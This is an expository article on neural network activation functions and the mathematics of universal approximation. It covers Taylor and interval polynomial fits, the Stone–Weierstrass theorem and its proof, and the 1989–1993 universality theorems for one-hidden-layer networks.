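# Neural network activation functions and polynomial approximation

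## What does it mean for a neural network to approximate a function?

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. It takes a list of numbers x = (x_1, …, x_d) as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes an output by repeating one simple operation many times. Approximation theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how closely simple functions can match complicated ones. For networks, this means studying which functions a given design can approximate, how closely, and how large the network must be. The classical simple functions are polynomials, such as 3x² − x + 1, and several of the main proofs about networks use polynomials as an intermediate step.

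### Units, layers and activation functions

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a number called the bias, and applies a fixed one-variable function σ, the activation function, to the total. The unit therefore computes σ(w·x + b), where w·x stands for w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d. In the earliest version, the McCulloch–Pitts model of 1943, σ was a step function that output 1 if the total was at least zero and 0 otherwise.

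The output of a single unit varies only along the direction w and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it, as Hutter points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*. Such functions are called ridge functions. The bowl x_1² + x_2² is not a ridge function, so no single unit can compute it, whatever σ is.

A network with one hidden layer adds up m units, each with its own weights and bias:

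f(x) = c_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + c_m σ(w_m·x + b_m), or Σ c_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) for short.

The number m is the width of the layer. Training adjusts the c_j, w_j and b_j but not σ, which the designer chooses. In a deep network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, writes each layer as σ(Wx + b), where W is a table with one row of weights per unit and σ acts on each entry of Wx + b separately. The network is a composition of these maps, and its depth is the number of layers.

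If σ is a straight line, a network with many layers can only compute what a single layer can. For example, if σ(t) = t, two layers give W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2, which multiplies out to (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2), a single layer. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the same calculation reduces any number of layers to one.

Five activation functions cover most of what follows.

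| Name | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | rises smoothly from 0 to 1 |
| Tanh | (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)) | rises smoothly from −1 to 1; equal to 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1 |
| ReLU | max(x, 0) | two straight pieces with a kink at zero |
| GELU | x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x | smooth; near ReLU for large positive or negative x, with a dip to about −0.17 |
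| SiLU | x/(1 + e^(−x)) | smooth; much like GELU, with a dip to about −0.28 |

Sigmoid and tanh were the dominant activation functions in the early decades of neural networks. ReLU spread in the 2010s with image-recognition networks, and GELU became prominent with the language model BERT in 2018.

### Equal, uniformly close, or close on average

People often claim that a network "can compute" some function. The phrase covers three claims of very different strength.

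The strictest sense of approximation is equality. A network Σ c_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) with two ReLU units can equal |x| at every real number, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. No finite ReLU network equals x² on an interval, because a ReLU network of one variable consists of finitely many straight pieces. Hutter observes that if σ is differentiable, so is every network built from it, and so a sigmoid network can never equal |x|, which has a corner at zero.

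Uniform approximation is a weaker requirement than exact equality. A network g approximates a target function f uniformly on a set K of inputs, to within a tolerance ε, if |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in K. For example, ten straight pieces of equal width, with their ends on the curve, approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 0.0025, and using more pieces reduces the error. A family of networks is universal if, for every continuous f, every compact K (closed and bounded, like a cube with its boundary) and every ε > 0, some network in the family approximates f uniformly on K to within ε. The network's width may grow as ε shrinks, and the definition doesn't limit how fast.

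The restriction to compact sets is needed because no finite network of sigmoid units can approximate x² over the whole real line. Each unit stays between 0 and 1, so a weighted sum of finitely many of them is bounded, while x² grows without bound.

Average approximation is weaker still. It requires only that the average of |g(x) − f(x)|, or of its square, be small under a chosen probability distribution over the inputs. Uniform closeness guarantees average closeness, but a function can be close on average and still be far off at some inputs. For example, suppose g matches f on the interval from 0 to 1 except for a spike of height 1 on a stretch of length 0.0001. If the inputs are spread evenly over the interval, the average error is below 0.0001, while the largest error is 1.

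Trained networks do show this gap between average and largest error. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 random samples of the one-variable function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. They chose this one network and target to illustrate the point, but they also cite a systematic empirical study of the same effect. Which measure matters depends on the use. A test on new data approximately measures average error, provided the new data resemble the training data. Someone who uses a network to solve a physical equation or control entry to a building probably cares about the largest error.

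### Polynomials in several variables

A monomial is a product of powers of the inputs, such as x_1²x_3. Its total degree is the sum of the exponents, here 3. A polynomial is a finite sum of monomials with numerical coefficients, and its total degree is the largest among its monomials. (A rival convention looks only at the largest single exponent, which would give x_1x_2 degree 1. Total degree gives it 2.)

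A polynomial of total degree at most n in d variables has C(n+d, d) coefficients, where the binomial coefficient C(n+d, d) is the number of ways to choose d things out of n+d. *Fast Construction of Efficient Cut Cell Quadratures* (2026) gives the same count. To derive it, we can place d dividers among n factors in a row. The factors before the first divider are copies of x_1, those between the first and second are copies of x_2, and so on, and any factors after the last divider are 1. Each arrangement of the n+d symbols gives one monomial of degree at most n, and each monomial arises once.

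For two variables and degree 2, the formula gives C(4, 2) = 6 monomials. *Multivariate approximation by polynomial and generalised rational functions* (2021) lists them by degree: a constant, then x and y, then x², xy and y².

A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and a general polynomial of degree 3 in them has C(787, 3) = 80,931,145 coefficients. At degree 10 the count is about 2.6 × 10²². A one-hidden-layer network of width 1,000 on the same image has 786,000 adjustable numbers. These counts are why nobody writes out a high-degree polynomial in hundreds of variables term by term, but they don't determine whether the polynomial or the network approximates a given function better.

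### Taylor polynomials and fits over an interval

There are two quite different ways to approximate a function f with a polynomial, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble when f is an activation function.

The first uses only what happens at one point a. The Taylor polynomial of degree n at a is

T_n(x) = f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + f″(a)(x − a)²/2! + … + f^(n)(a)(x − a)^n/n!,

where f^(n) is the n-th derivative. It matches f at a in value and in the first n derivatives. Folland, in *Taylor’s Formula*, proves that it is the only polynomial of degree at most n whose error shrinks faster than (x − a)^n as x approaches a. In that sense it is the best fit near a.

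Away from a, the approximation error is the remainder, f(x) − T_n(x). If f has n+1 derivatives, the remainder equals f^(n+1)(t)(x − a)^(n+1)/(n+1)! for some point t between a and x. Since t is usually unknown, in practice one bounds f^(n+1) over the whole interval between a and x.

The exponential function is the standard example, since every derivative of e^x is e^x. At a = 0 the Taylor polynomial is 1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^n/n!, and the remainder is e^t x^(n+1)/(n+1)! for some t between 0 and x. For x = −1 and n = 10, the remainder is at most 1/11! in absolute value, or about 0.000000025. The lecture notes *Taylor polynomials and Taylor's theorem* use this polynomial to approximate 1/e as 0.367879464, while the true value begins 0.367879441.

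At x = −10, the same polynomial of degree 10 gives about 1,343, while e^(−10) is about 0.00005. Raising the degree fixes this, because for any fixed x the factorial eventually outgrows the power, but the degree needed can be very high. According to the notes, approximating sin 355 to within 0.001 takes a Taylor polynomial at 0 of degree 967, and the lower-degree polynomials reach values as large as 1.6 × 10¹⁵².

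Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial does not always reduce its error. The inverse tangent is smooth on the whole line, yet its Taylor polynomials at 0 converge to it only for x between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid's series also converges only within a finite distance of 0. The function equal to e^(−1/x²) for x ≠ 0 and to 0 at x = 0 is a more extreme case. It shrinks faster than any power of x as x approaches 0, and all its derivatives there equal 0. Its Taylor polynomials at 0 are therefore all the zero polynomial, so the remainder at every degree is the function itself, which is about 0.018 at x = 0.5 and 0.37 at x = 1.

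The second way is to choose an interval and look for the polynomial with the smallest error across it, measured as the largest error or as an average. This method doesn't use derivatives. By the Weierstrass theorem, polynomials can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a closed interval, including the flat function above and |x|, which has no derivative at its corner.

The coefficients behave differently too. A Taylor coefficient is a derivative at a point divided by a factorial, so going up a degree adds a term and leaves the earlier terms alone. A fit over an interval has no such stability. For e^x on the interval from 0 to 1, with the average squared error as the measure, the two methods give:

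| Degree | Taylor polynomial at 0 | Best fit on the interval from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.718 |
| 1 | 1 + x | 0.873 + 1.690x |
| 2 | 1 + x + 0.5x² | 1.013 + 0.851x + 0.839x² |

Going from degree 1 to degree 2 changes every coefficient in the right-hand column and halves the slope term. The fit is more accurate than the Taylor polynomial far from zero. At degree 2, its largest error on the interval is about 0.015, against 0.218 for the Taylor polynomial. Very close to zero, the Taylor polynomial is more accurate, with an error of about 0.0002 at x = 0.1, against about 0.0013 for the fit. So the coefficient of x² in a function's polynomial approximation means little unless we also name the point or interval and the measure of error.

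### Being able to approximate a function is not learning it

A network can approximate f if suitable weights exist. Training has to find them, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a set of examples. Hutter calls representation "necessary but not sufficient for learnability", and Berzal adds that approximation theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent will reach the right weights or that a network fitted to finite data will do well on new data.

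The search can fail even when a network can represent the function. A parity function takes a string of bits and outputs whether a chosen subset of them contains an odd number of ones. If the bits are written as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, a parity is a monomial, the product of the chosen bits. Networks whose size grows linearly with the number of bits can compute parities exactly. Yet Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, recall a proof that gradient descent cannot learn an unknown parity in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. The proof assumes the usual model of gradient descent, in which the algorithm has access only to approximate averages over the data. More generally, *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that a network can typically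 learn fewer functions from a given starting point than it can express.

Too little data can also limit accuracy, even if the search is perfect. Take a class of functions that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights approximate uniformly to within n^(−α). Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, show that with d inputs, no method that works from N samples can guarantee a uniform error that falls faster than roughly N^(−1/d) across the whole class, however large α is. For the analogous class defined with polynomials, N samples are enough for an error of about N^(−α).

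Suppose the target is an unknown ReLU network with 15 inputs, 7 layers, at most 45 units per layer and no coefficient above 2. Berner and colleagues showed that any algorithm would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe to guarantee uniform accuracy of 1/1024. The number of samples needed to guarantee a small average squared error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. By contrast, m samples exactly determine a one-variable polynomial of degree less than m.

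These are worst-case results, and a particular target may well be easy. Berner and colleagues mention one exception, in which someone knows in advance that polynomials approximate the target efficiently. That person could fit a polynomial to the samples first and then build a network that computes it. Most of the network's weights would then be fixed before any training, which is very different from how people use deep learning.

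## What does the Stone–Weierstrass theorem say, and when does it apply to networks?

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can uniformly approximate every continuous function on a closed interval.

Hutter sketches a short proof by averaging. Given a continuous function f, we rescale the interval to run from 0 to 1, subtract a straight line so that f equals 0 at both ends, and treat f as 0 outside the interval. We then replace each value f(x) by a weighted average of the values f(s), with weights c_n(1 − (x − s)²)^n, where the constant c_n makes the weights total 1. As n grows, the weights concentrate around s = x, and the averages approach f uniformly. For each fixed s, the weight is a polynomial in x of degree 2n. Averaging over s changes only the coefficients, so the result is also a polynomial in x.

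Marshall Stone generalised Weierstrass's theorem in 1937, replacing the interval with any compact set and the polynomials with any family of functions that has a few algebraic properties. He published a simpler proof in 1948.

### Stone's conditions

Let K be a compact set and A a family of continuous real-valued functions on K. A is an algebra if it contains f + g, fg and cf for all f and g in A and every real number c. A separates points if, for any two different points x and y in K, some f in A has f(x) ≠ f(y).

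The Stone–Weierstrass theorem states that if an algebra A contains the constants and separates points, then A is dense, meaning that its members can uniformly approximate every continuous function on K.

Polynomials in several variables meet the theorem's conditions on any compact set. Sums, multiples and products of polynomials are polynomials, and so are constants. Any two different points differ in some coordinate x_i, so the polynomial x_i takes different values at them. Polynomials in d variables can therefore uniformly approximate every continuous function on a cube in d dimensions.

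The family has to separate points to approximate every continuous function. Suppose every f in A takes equal values at x and y, while the values of a continuous target g differ there by δ. A single value cannot be closer than δ/2 to both g(x) and g(y), so every f in A has an error of at least δ/2. For example, polynomials in x², such as 3x⁴ − x² + 1, take the same value at −1 and 1, so on the interval from −1 to 1 none of them approximates the function x with an error below 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, x² does separate points, and polynomials in x² can approximate every continuous function, including x, to any accuracy.

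Requiring A to contain the constants rules out families such as the polynomials with no constant term, which all equal 0 at x = 0. Some versions of the theorem instead require only that there is no point where every member of A equals 0.

### From square roots to maxima: the proof

Stone's proof turns products into maxima and minima, and then builds the approximation out of those. The link between them is the square root.

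Take a number t between 0 and 1, start from w = 0 and repeat the step w ← w + (t − w²)/2. If w² is below t, the step raises w. Each iterate is a polynomial in t, and the first three are

t/2,  t − t²/8,  3t/2 − 5t²/8 + t³/8 − t⁴/128.

At t = 1 they equal 0.5, 0.875 and about 0.992. To see that they approach √t for every t, factor t − w² as (√t − w)(√t + w). The error after a step is then

√t − w_new = (√t − w)(1 − (√t + w)/2).

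When w is between 0 and √t, the last factor is between 0 and 1 − √t/2. So w never exceeds √t, and after n steps the error is at most √t(1 − √t/2)^n. This bound is less than 2/(n + 1) for every t from 0 to 1, so the convergence is uniform.

Now let f be a member of the algebra A. A continuous function on a compact set is bounded, so |f| ≤ M for some number M. Putting t = (f/M)² into the iterates gives polynomials in f that approach |f|/M. Polynomials in f belong to A, so members of A can approximate |f|. They can therefore approximate maxima and minima as well, because

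max(f, g) = (f + g + |f − g|)/2 and min(f, g) = (f + g − |f − g|)/2.

What remains is to assemble an approximation to a continuous target F. For any two points a and b, choose a function h in A with h(a) ≠ h(b). Then

g_ab(x) = F(a) + (F(b) − F(a))·(h(x) − h(a))/(h(b) − h(a))

belongs to A and equals F at both a and b. Elsewhere it may be far off.

For a fixed a, each g_ab is below F + ε in some neighbourhood of b, because g_ab and F are continuous and agree at b. Because K is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. The minimum of the corresponding functions, g_a, is below F + ε on all of K and equals F at a. Each g_a is therefore above F − ε in some neighbourhood of a, and as a varies, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover K. The maximum of the corresponding g_a is above F − ε on all of K, and below F + ε because each g_a is. This maximum is within ε of F at every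 point, and members of A can approximate it as closely as we like.

### Sigmoid networks are not closed under products

The Stone–Weierstrass theorem does not apply directly to one-hidden-layer sigmoid networks, because the product of two such networks is generally not another one. These networks do satisfy most of the theorem's conditions. Adding two of them gives a wider one, a unit with zero weights is a constant, and a unit whose weights satisfy w·x ≠ w·y separates x from y. Berzal describes the theorem as covering algebraic structures such as neural networks with nonlinear activations, but that description is too broad for the usual activation functions.

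The square of a single sigmoid is already a counterexample, and the quickest way to prove it is to let the input be a complex number z. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is infinite where e^(−z) = −1, which happens at iπ and at every other odd multiple of iπ. Close to iπ,

σ(iπ + h) = 1/(1 − e^(−h)) ≈ 1/h.

A point where a function grows like 1/h is a simple pole, and one where it grows like 1/h² is a double pole. So σ has a simple pole at iπ, and σ² has a double one.

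A unit σ(wz + b) with w ≠ 0 has simple poles where wz + b is an odd multiple of iπ, and no other poles. (*Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) gives the equivalent list for tanh and uses it to show that a tanh network with no redundant units cannot equal zero everywhere.) If several units in a finite sum share a pole, their 1/h terms add up or cancel, but they never produce 1/h². If σ² equalled such a sum on an interval of real numbers, the two functions would agree throughout the complex plane, including at their poles. But σ² has a 1/h² term at each of its poles, so no finite one-hidden-layer sigmoid network equals σ² on any interval.

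ReLU networks are not closed under products either, since ReLU(x)² equals x² for positive x, and no finite ReLU network equals x² on an interval.

Sigmoid networks can still approximate σ² closely, but a proof of universality can't start by assuming that they form an algebra. Three common ways around this are to use units whose products are again sums of units, to allow products and remove them afterwards, or to replace products with maxima.

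### Exponential and cosine units

If the activation function is e^t, the product of two units is a third unit:

e^(u·x + b) · e^(v·x + c) = e^((u + v)·x + (b + c)).

Multiplying a network of width m by one of width n therefore gives a network of width mn. Liang and Shi (2022), in *Lecture 4 Approximation II*, check Stone's other conditions for this family. To separate x from y, they use a unit whose exponent is 0 at x and 1 at y, so its output is 1 at x and e at y. One-hidden-layer networks with exponential units are therefore universal.

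Cosine units work in the same way, because cos α · cos β = ½cos(α + β) + ½cos(α − β). The product of networks of widths m and n now has width 2mn. A cosine unit is useful because it is bounded and depends on one variable, w·x + b. If sigmoid units can approximate a cosine of one variable, they can approximate every cosine network, and so every continuous function.

### The 1989 proof of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White

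Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, carried out that plan for a very broad class of activation functions. They began with networks that can multiply. In what they call a ΣΠ network, each term of the sum is a product of several units:

Σ_j β_j G(A_j1(x)) · G(A_j2(x)) · … ,

where each A_jk(x) has the form w·x + b. These networks form an algebra by construction. If G is continuous and not constant, it takes different values at some two numbers p and q. For any two points x and y, one can choose A with A(x) = p and A(y) = q, so the family separates points. Stone's theorem then shows that ΣΠ networks are universal for every continuous, nonconstant G.

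ΣΠ networks are universal even with G(t) = t, which makes them exactly the polynomials. This depends on the products, because an ordinary one-hidden-layer network with a polynomial activation function is not universal.

To remove the products, Hornik and colleagues took G to be the cosine. Sums of products of cosines can approximate any continuous function, and repeated use of the cosine identity turns every such expression into a plain sum Σ a_j cos(A_j(x)). (The paper's appendix misprints the identity as cos a · cos b = cos(a + b) − cos(a − b). The argument survives, since it needs only that the product be some sum of cosines.)

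They then replaced the cosines with ordinary units. Their theorem covers every "squashing function", a function that never decreases and tends to 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right, such as the sigmoid or the step function. The inputs lie in a compact set and the sum has finitely many terms, so each cosine is needed only on a bounded interval from −M to M. On that interval, a finite sum of shifted and reflected copies of one S-shaped curve equals the cosine exactly. The curve is 0 up to −π/2, (1 + sin λ)/2 from −π/2 to π/2, and 1 after that.

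A staircase of units of the desired type approximates the S-shaped curve. Let Q be a whole number with 1/Q < ε/2, and let the marks be the points where the curve reaches the heights 1/Q, 2/Q and so on. The staircase is the sum of Q − 1 copies of the squashing function, each scaled to height 1/Q and compressed so that it rises almost entirely between two neighbouring marks. This sum stays within ε of the curve along the whole line. For ε = 0.01, approximating half a wave of one cosine this way takes 200 units.

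ReLU grows without bound, so it is not a squashing function. But Liang and Shi point out that ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is a squashing function, so one-hidden-layer ReLU networks are universal too.

*A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) attributes the first universal approximation theorems in general to Stone–Weierstrass. That is right for this proof, but George Cybenko, who independently proved the case of uniform approximation at about the same time, used the Hahn–Banach theorem, a result about linear functionals.

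### Deep ReLU networks and the lattice version

The last stage of Stone's proof used only maxima, minima and functions with prescribed values at two points, which gives a version of the theorem without products. A family of functions is a lattice if it contains max(f, g) and min(f, g) whenever it contains f and g. A lattice L of continuous functions on a compact set with at least two points is dense if, for any two different points x and y and any numbers p and q, some f in L has f(x) = p and f(y) = q.

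ReLU networks of arbitrary depth satisfy both conditions. A function of the form w·x + b can take any two values at any two points, and ReLU units can represent it exactly. For maxima and minima,

max(f, g) = f + ReLU(g − f) and min(f, g) = f − ReLU(f − g).

To compute max(f, g), we can place networks for f and g side by side and add a hidden layer with three units: ReLU(g − f), ReLU(f) and ReLU(−f). The last two carry f forward, since f = ReLU(f) − ReLU(−f). If one network is shallower than the other, extra layers can carry its output forward in the same way. To take the maximum of 1,000 functions, we can take the maximum of each pair, then pair the results and repeat until one function remains, which adds ten layers.

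The extra depth is necessary for this argument when there are two or more inputs. The maximum of the single units ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) is max(0, x, y), which bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network bends only along full lines, one for each unit, so it cannot equal max(0, x, y).

The lattice version is most useful when a network must satisfy a constraint that products would break. For example, a function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. Designers impose this limit to protect networks against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause large errors. Products can exceed the limit, since x is 1-Lipschitz on the interval from 0 to 1 but x² has slope 2 at x = 1. The maximum of two 1-Lipschitz functions, however, is always 1-Lipschitz. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proves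 a restricted lattice theorem, which requires the two prescribed values p and q to differ by no more than the distance between the points.

The ReLU formula for the maximum is a poor fit for these networks because its intermediate step, g − f, can double a change in its inputs. The 2018 paper instead introduces GroupSort, an activation function that sorts small groups of numbers. It turns a pair (f, g) into its maximum and minimum. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, ReLU is also enough if the network is residual, meaning each layer adds a correction to its input.

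Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, extended the restricted theorem to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their result covers only networks that output a single number. Vectors have no natural order, so "the larger of two vectors" has no standard meaning, and the lattice argument doesn't work for networks that output vectors. The 2018 paper describes one exception. When distances are measured by the largest change in any coordinate, each output can be treated separately. The general case was still open in October 2026, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*.

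### "Distinguish implies express"

Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues (2025), in *If you can distinguish, you can express*, interpret Stone's theorem as a statement about information. For any set S of continuous functions on a compact set, the functions built from S and the constants by addition and multiplication are dense exactly when S separates points, meaning that the functions in S jointly distinguish every pair of inputs. Combinations of them can then approximate every continuous function as closely as desired. If S doesn't separate points, the δ/2 argument shows that this is impossible for some continuous functions.

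This reading is useful for inputs other than points in a cube. For example, a graph (nodes joined by edges) can represent a molecule or a social network. The order in which a computer lists the nodes is arbitrary, so a graph neural network must give the same output for every ordering. In the standard design, called message passing, each node repeatedly updates its numbers using its own and its neighbours' numbers, and the network then combines the numbers from all the nodes.

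A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes with two neighbours each. If all nodes start with the same numbers, they stay identical through every round of messages, and the network's output is the same for both graphs. The ring contains no triangles and the other graph contains two, so any such network used to count triangles is wrong by at least 1 on one of them.

Blum-Smith and colleagues argue more generally that a universal graph network would distinguish every pair of graphs that differ by more than the order of their nodes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for doing that, so standard graph networks should not be universal unless their size grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph. For plain message passing, the six-node example rules out universality without any assumption about computational difficulty.

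A generalised Stone–Weierstrass theorem also covers networks that cannot distinguish all inputs. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) uses it to show that message-passing networks can approximate any continuous, order-independent target that takes the same value on any two graphs the networks cannot distinguish. The same pairs of graphs are indistinguishable to the Weisfeiler–Leman test, an older procedure that repeatedly recolours each node according to the colours of its neighbours.

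The slogan fails if a network can distinguish inputs but cannot combine what it has found. Take three numbers whose order should not matter, and a network that applies the same one-variable function φ to each and adds the results: F(x) = φ(x_1) + φ(x_2) + φ(x_3), where the hidden units can make φ as complicated as we like. Networks of this form separate any two sets of three numbers. For instance, the sums of the numbers, of their squares and of their cubes together determine the numbers up to order. Yet every such F satisfies

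F(1, 1, 0) − F(1, 0, 0) − F(0, 1, 0) + F(0, 0, 0) = 0,

while the same combination equals 1 for the target x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3. So at one of those four points the error is at least 1/4. Stone's theorem doesn't apply because the product of two such sums is not another such sum.

Blum-Smith and colleagues compare three designs of this type, all with one hidden layer, and report that all three distinguish every pair of inputs that differ by more than order. With three or more inputs, though, only the largest design can approximate every continuous function that ignores order. Its hidden layer consists of blocks with one unit for each possible ordering of the inputs, which for ten inputs means 3,628,800 units per block. An alternative that needs less computation is to add an ordinary shallow network at the end. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (2025) states that this is enough,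 provided that the earlier layers separate the inputs. The final network can approximate polynomials in the separating features, so the earlier layers don't need to multiply them.

Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, divided their proof in the same way. In a causal transformer, the output at each position depends only on the inputs up to that position. They sought one network that works for all sequence lengths, whereas most earlier results chose a different network for each length. They assumed a common bound on how fast neighbouring inputs can vary, which makes the set of all such sequences, together with their continuous limits, compact. Each attention head, which computes a weighted average over the inputs so far, yields one number, and any two different histories differ in at least one of these numbers.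 By Stone–Weierstrass, a polynomial in finitely many of them approximates the target, and a ReLU network approximates the polynomial.

The result depends heavily on the compactness assumption. In experiments, measurements of physical systems fitted this assumption at the scales observed, but the input vectors that represent text did not, so the result does not establish universality for language models reading ordinary prose. The network also cannot distinguish enough inputs if it uses position only to set its attention weights. In that case it cannot recover how far along the sequence it is, and its error on that simple target is at least 1/2.

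The theorem has a smaller role in other work on transformers. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) uses it for one routine step, replacing a continuous function of all the input coordinates with a polynomial. Fraiman (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations*, studies target functions whose values are probability distributions and notes that the classical theorem does not apply to them directly.

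### No rate, no network size and no series

Stone–Weierstrass guarantees that an approximation exists but gives no general bound on its complexity, and no such bound could hold for all continuous functions. For any sequence of positive errors that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some continuous function is so irregular that, for every n, the best polynomial of degree n has an error at least as large as the nth term.

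Hornik and colleagues said that their proof did not establish how many units a network needs. They still concluded that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. That is correct, but it gives an engineer little help in telling these causes apart without knowing how many units are enough. The separating features raise a similar problem. Blum-Smith and colleagues note that a small set of features can have the same expressive power as a much larger one, but the rates of approximation may differ and are generally unknown.

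Obtaining a rate requires further assumptions about the target. For causal transformers, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré added a smoothness condition and bounded the prediction error after training on N sequences by a multiple of (log log N / log N)^(β/(d+2)), where d is the number of coordinates per input and β measures the smoothness. With d = 1 and β = 1, increasing N from a million to a trillion lowers this bound by only about 14%.

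The approximating polynomials also don't have to be the partial sums of a single power series. For example, with t = x², the iterates of the square-root iteration approach |x| uniformly on the interval from −1 to 1. Each step adds exactly 1/2 to the coefficient of x², because the square of an iterate contains no power of x below the fourth. The coefficient is therefore n/2 after n steps and grows without limit. No power series in x can equal |x| near 0, because a power series that converges around 0 has a derivative there and |x| does not.

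## Which activation functions let one hidden layer approximate every continuous function?

A network with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function if its activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. Mathematicians did not prove this until 1993. In 1989, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White had proved it for squashing functions, which never decrease and level off at 0 and 1. Later proofs removed these requirements one at a time.

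### From sigmoidal to bounded activation functions

Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, list three nearly simultaneous proofs from 1989 that one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function. Hornik and colleagues, Cybenko, and Ken-ichi Funahashi each used a different technique. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, treated every continuous activation function σ that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞, even if σ rises and falls in between.

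Cybenko argued by contradiction. Suppose that networks with activation function σ cannot approximate some continuous function on the cube. Two standard theorems, Hahn–Banach and Riesz representation, then supply a signed measure μ, which assigns positive or negative mass to parts of the cube. This μ is not zero, yet

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for all weights w and biases b.

Such measures exist for some activation functions. If σ(t) = t and there is one input, we can put mass 1 at x = 0, mass −2 at x = 1/2 and mass 1 at x = 1. The values of any straight line at these three points, weighted by these masses, sum to 0.

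No such measure exists for sigmoidal σ. Multiplying w and b by a growing factor makes the unit approach a step that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so μ must give total mass zero to every half-space. This alone doesn't make μ zero, because positive and negative masses can cancel. But sums of steps along a direction w form staircases, which can approximate any continuous function of w·x, so the integrals of cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) against μ are also zero. These integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, and only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that is zero everywhere.

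Cybenko was interested in classification, where the target function jumps from one label to another. A continuous network cannot approximate a jump uniformly, but Cybenko showed that it can be within ε of the correct label everywhere except on a region of volume at most ε.

The limits 0 and 1 turned out not to matter. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, kept Cybenko's framework but used deeper Fourier analysis to rule out the measure μ for every bounded, non-constant σ. If σ is also continuous, the networks are universal. This brought in functions such as sin t, the bump e^(−t²) and sin(t)/t. If σ is not continuous, Hornik's theorem still gives approximation on average. (The printed statement of that theorem says "unbounded", but the abstract and the proof both assume a bounded function.)

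ReLU, GELU and SiLU are unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hornik pointed out that its conclusion still holds if some network built from σ is bounded and non-constant. This covers ReLU, through the difference ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) used earlier, and SiLU, since SiLU(t) − SiLU(t − 1) tends to 0 as t → −∞ and to 1 as t → ∞. Hornik also noted that exponential units are universal and polynomial ones are not, though both are unbounded, so boundedness evidently doesn't determine which activation functions are universal.

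### The 1993 theorem

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, found the right place. They put two conditions on the regularity of σ:

- On every bounded interval, σ is bounded, except perhaps on a set of length zero.
- The points where σ is discontinuous, together with all the limit points of that set, have total length zero.

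For such σ, with any number of inputs, one-hidden-layer networks are universal if and only if σ does not equal a polynomial almost everywhere, meaning everywhere outside a set of length zero. (For discontinuous σ, the largest error likewise ignores sets of length zero.)

All continuous functions and the step function meet both conditions. The function equal to sin(1/t) for t ≠ 0 and to 0 at t = 0 also meets them, although it has no limit at 0 from either side. The function 1/t fails the first condition because it is unbounded near 0. An increasing function with a small jump at every rational number fails the second because the limit points of the rationals fill the line, even though the rationals themselves have total length zero.

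*On shallow feedforward neural networks with inputs from a topological space* (2025) calls this the most general result in the area. But Hutter lists a slightly weaker condition, that σ be bounded and Riemann-integrable on every finite interval, which also admits the increasing function with those jumps.

Leshno and colleagues also showed that polynomial activations still fail and nonpolynomial ones still work under the more lenient measure of average error, at least when the inputs stay in a bounded region and their distribution has a density.

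### Schwartz's theorem of 1944

Hutter credits the first proof to Laurent Schwartz, and Mukherjee and Talukdar note that a 1999 survey by Allan Pinkus, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, did the same. Schwartz deserves the credit for continuous activation functions, although his *Sur certaines familles non fondamentales de fonctions continues* (1944) is not about networks.

Schwartz asked when sums of shifted and rescaled copies of a continuous function U of n variables fail to approximate some continuous function. For n = 1, this happens only if U is a polynomial. This is the 1993 theorem for continuous σ and one input, and *Density in Approximation Theory* (Pinkus, 2005) presents it as a special case of Schwartz's result.

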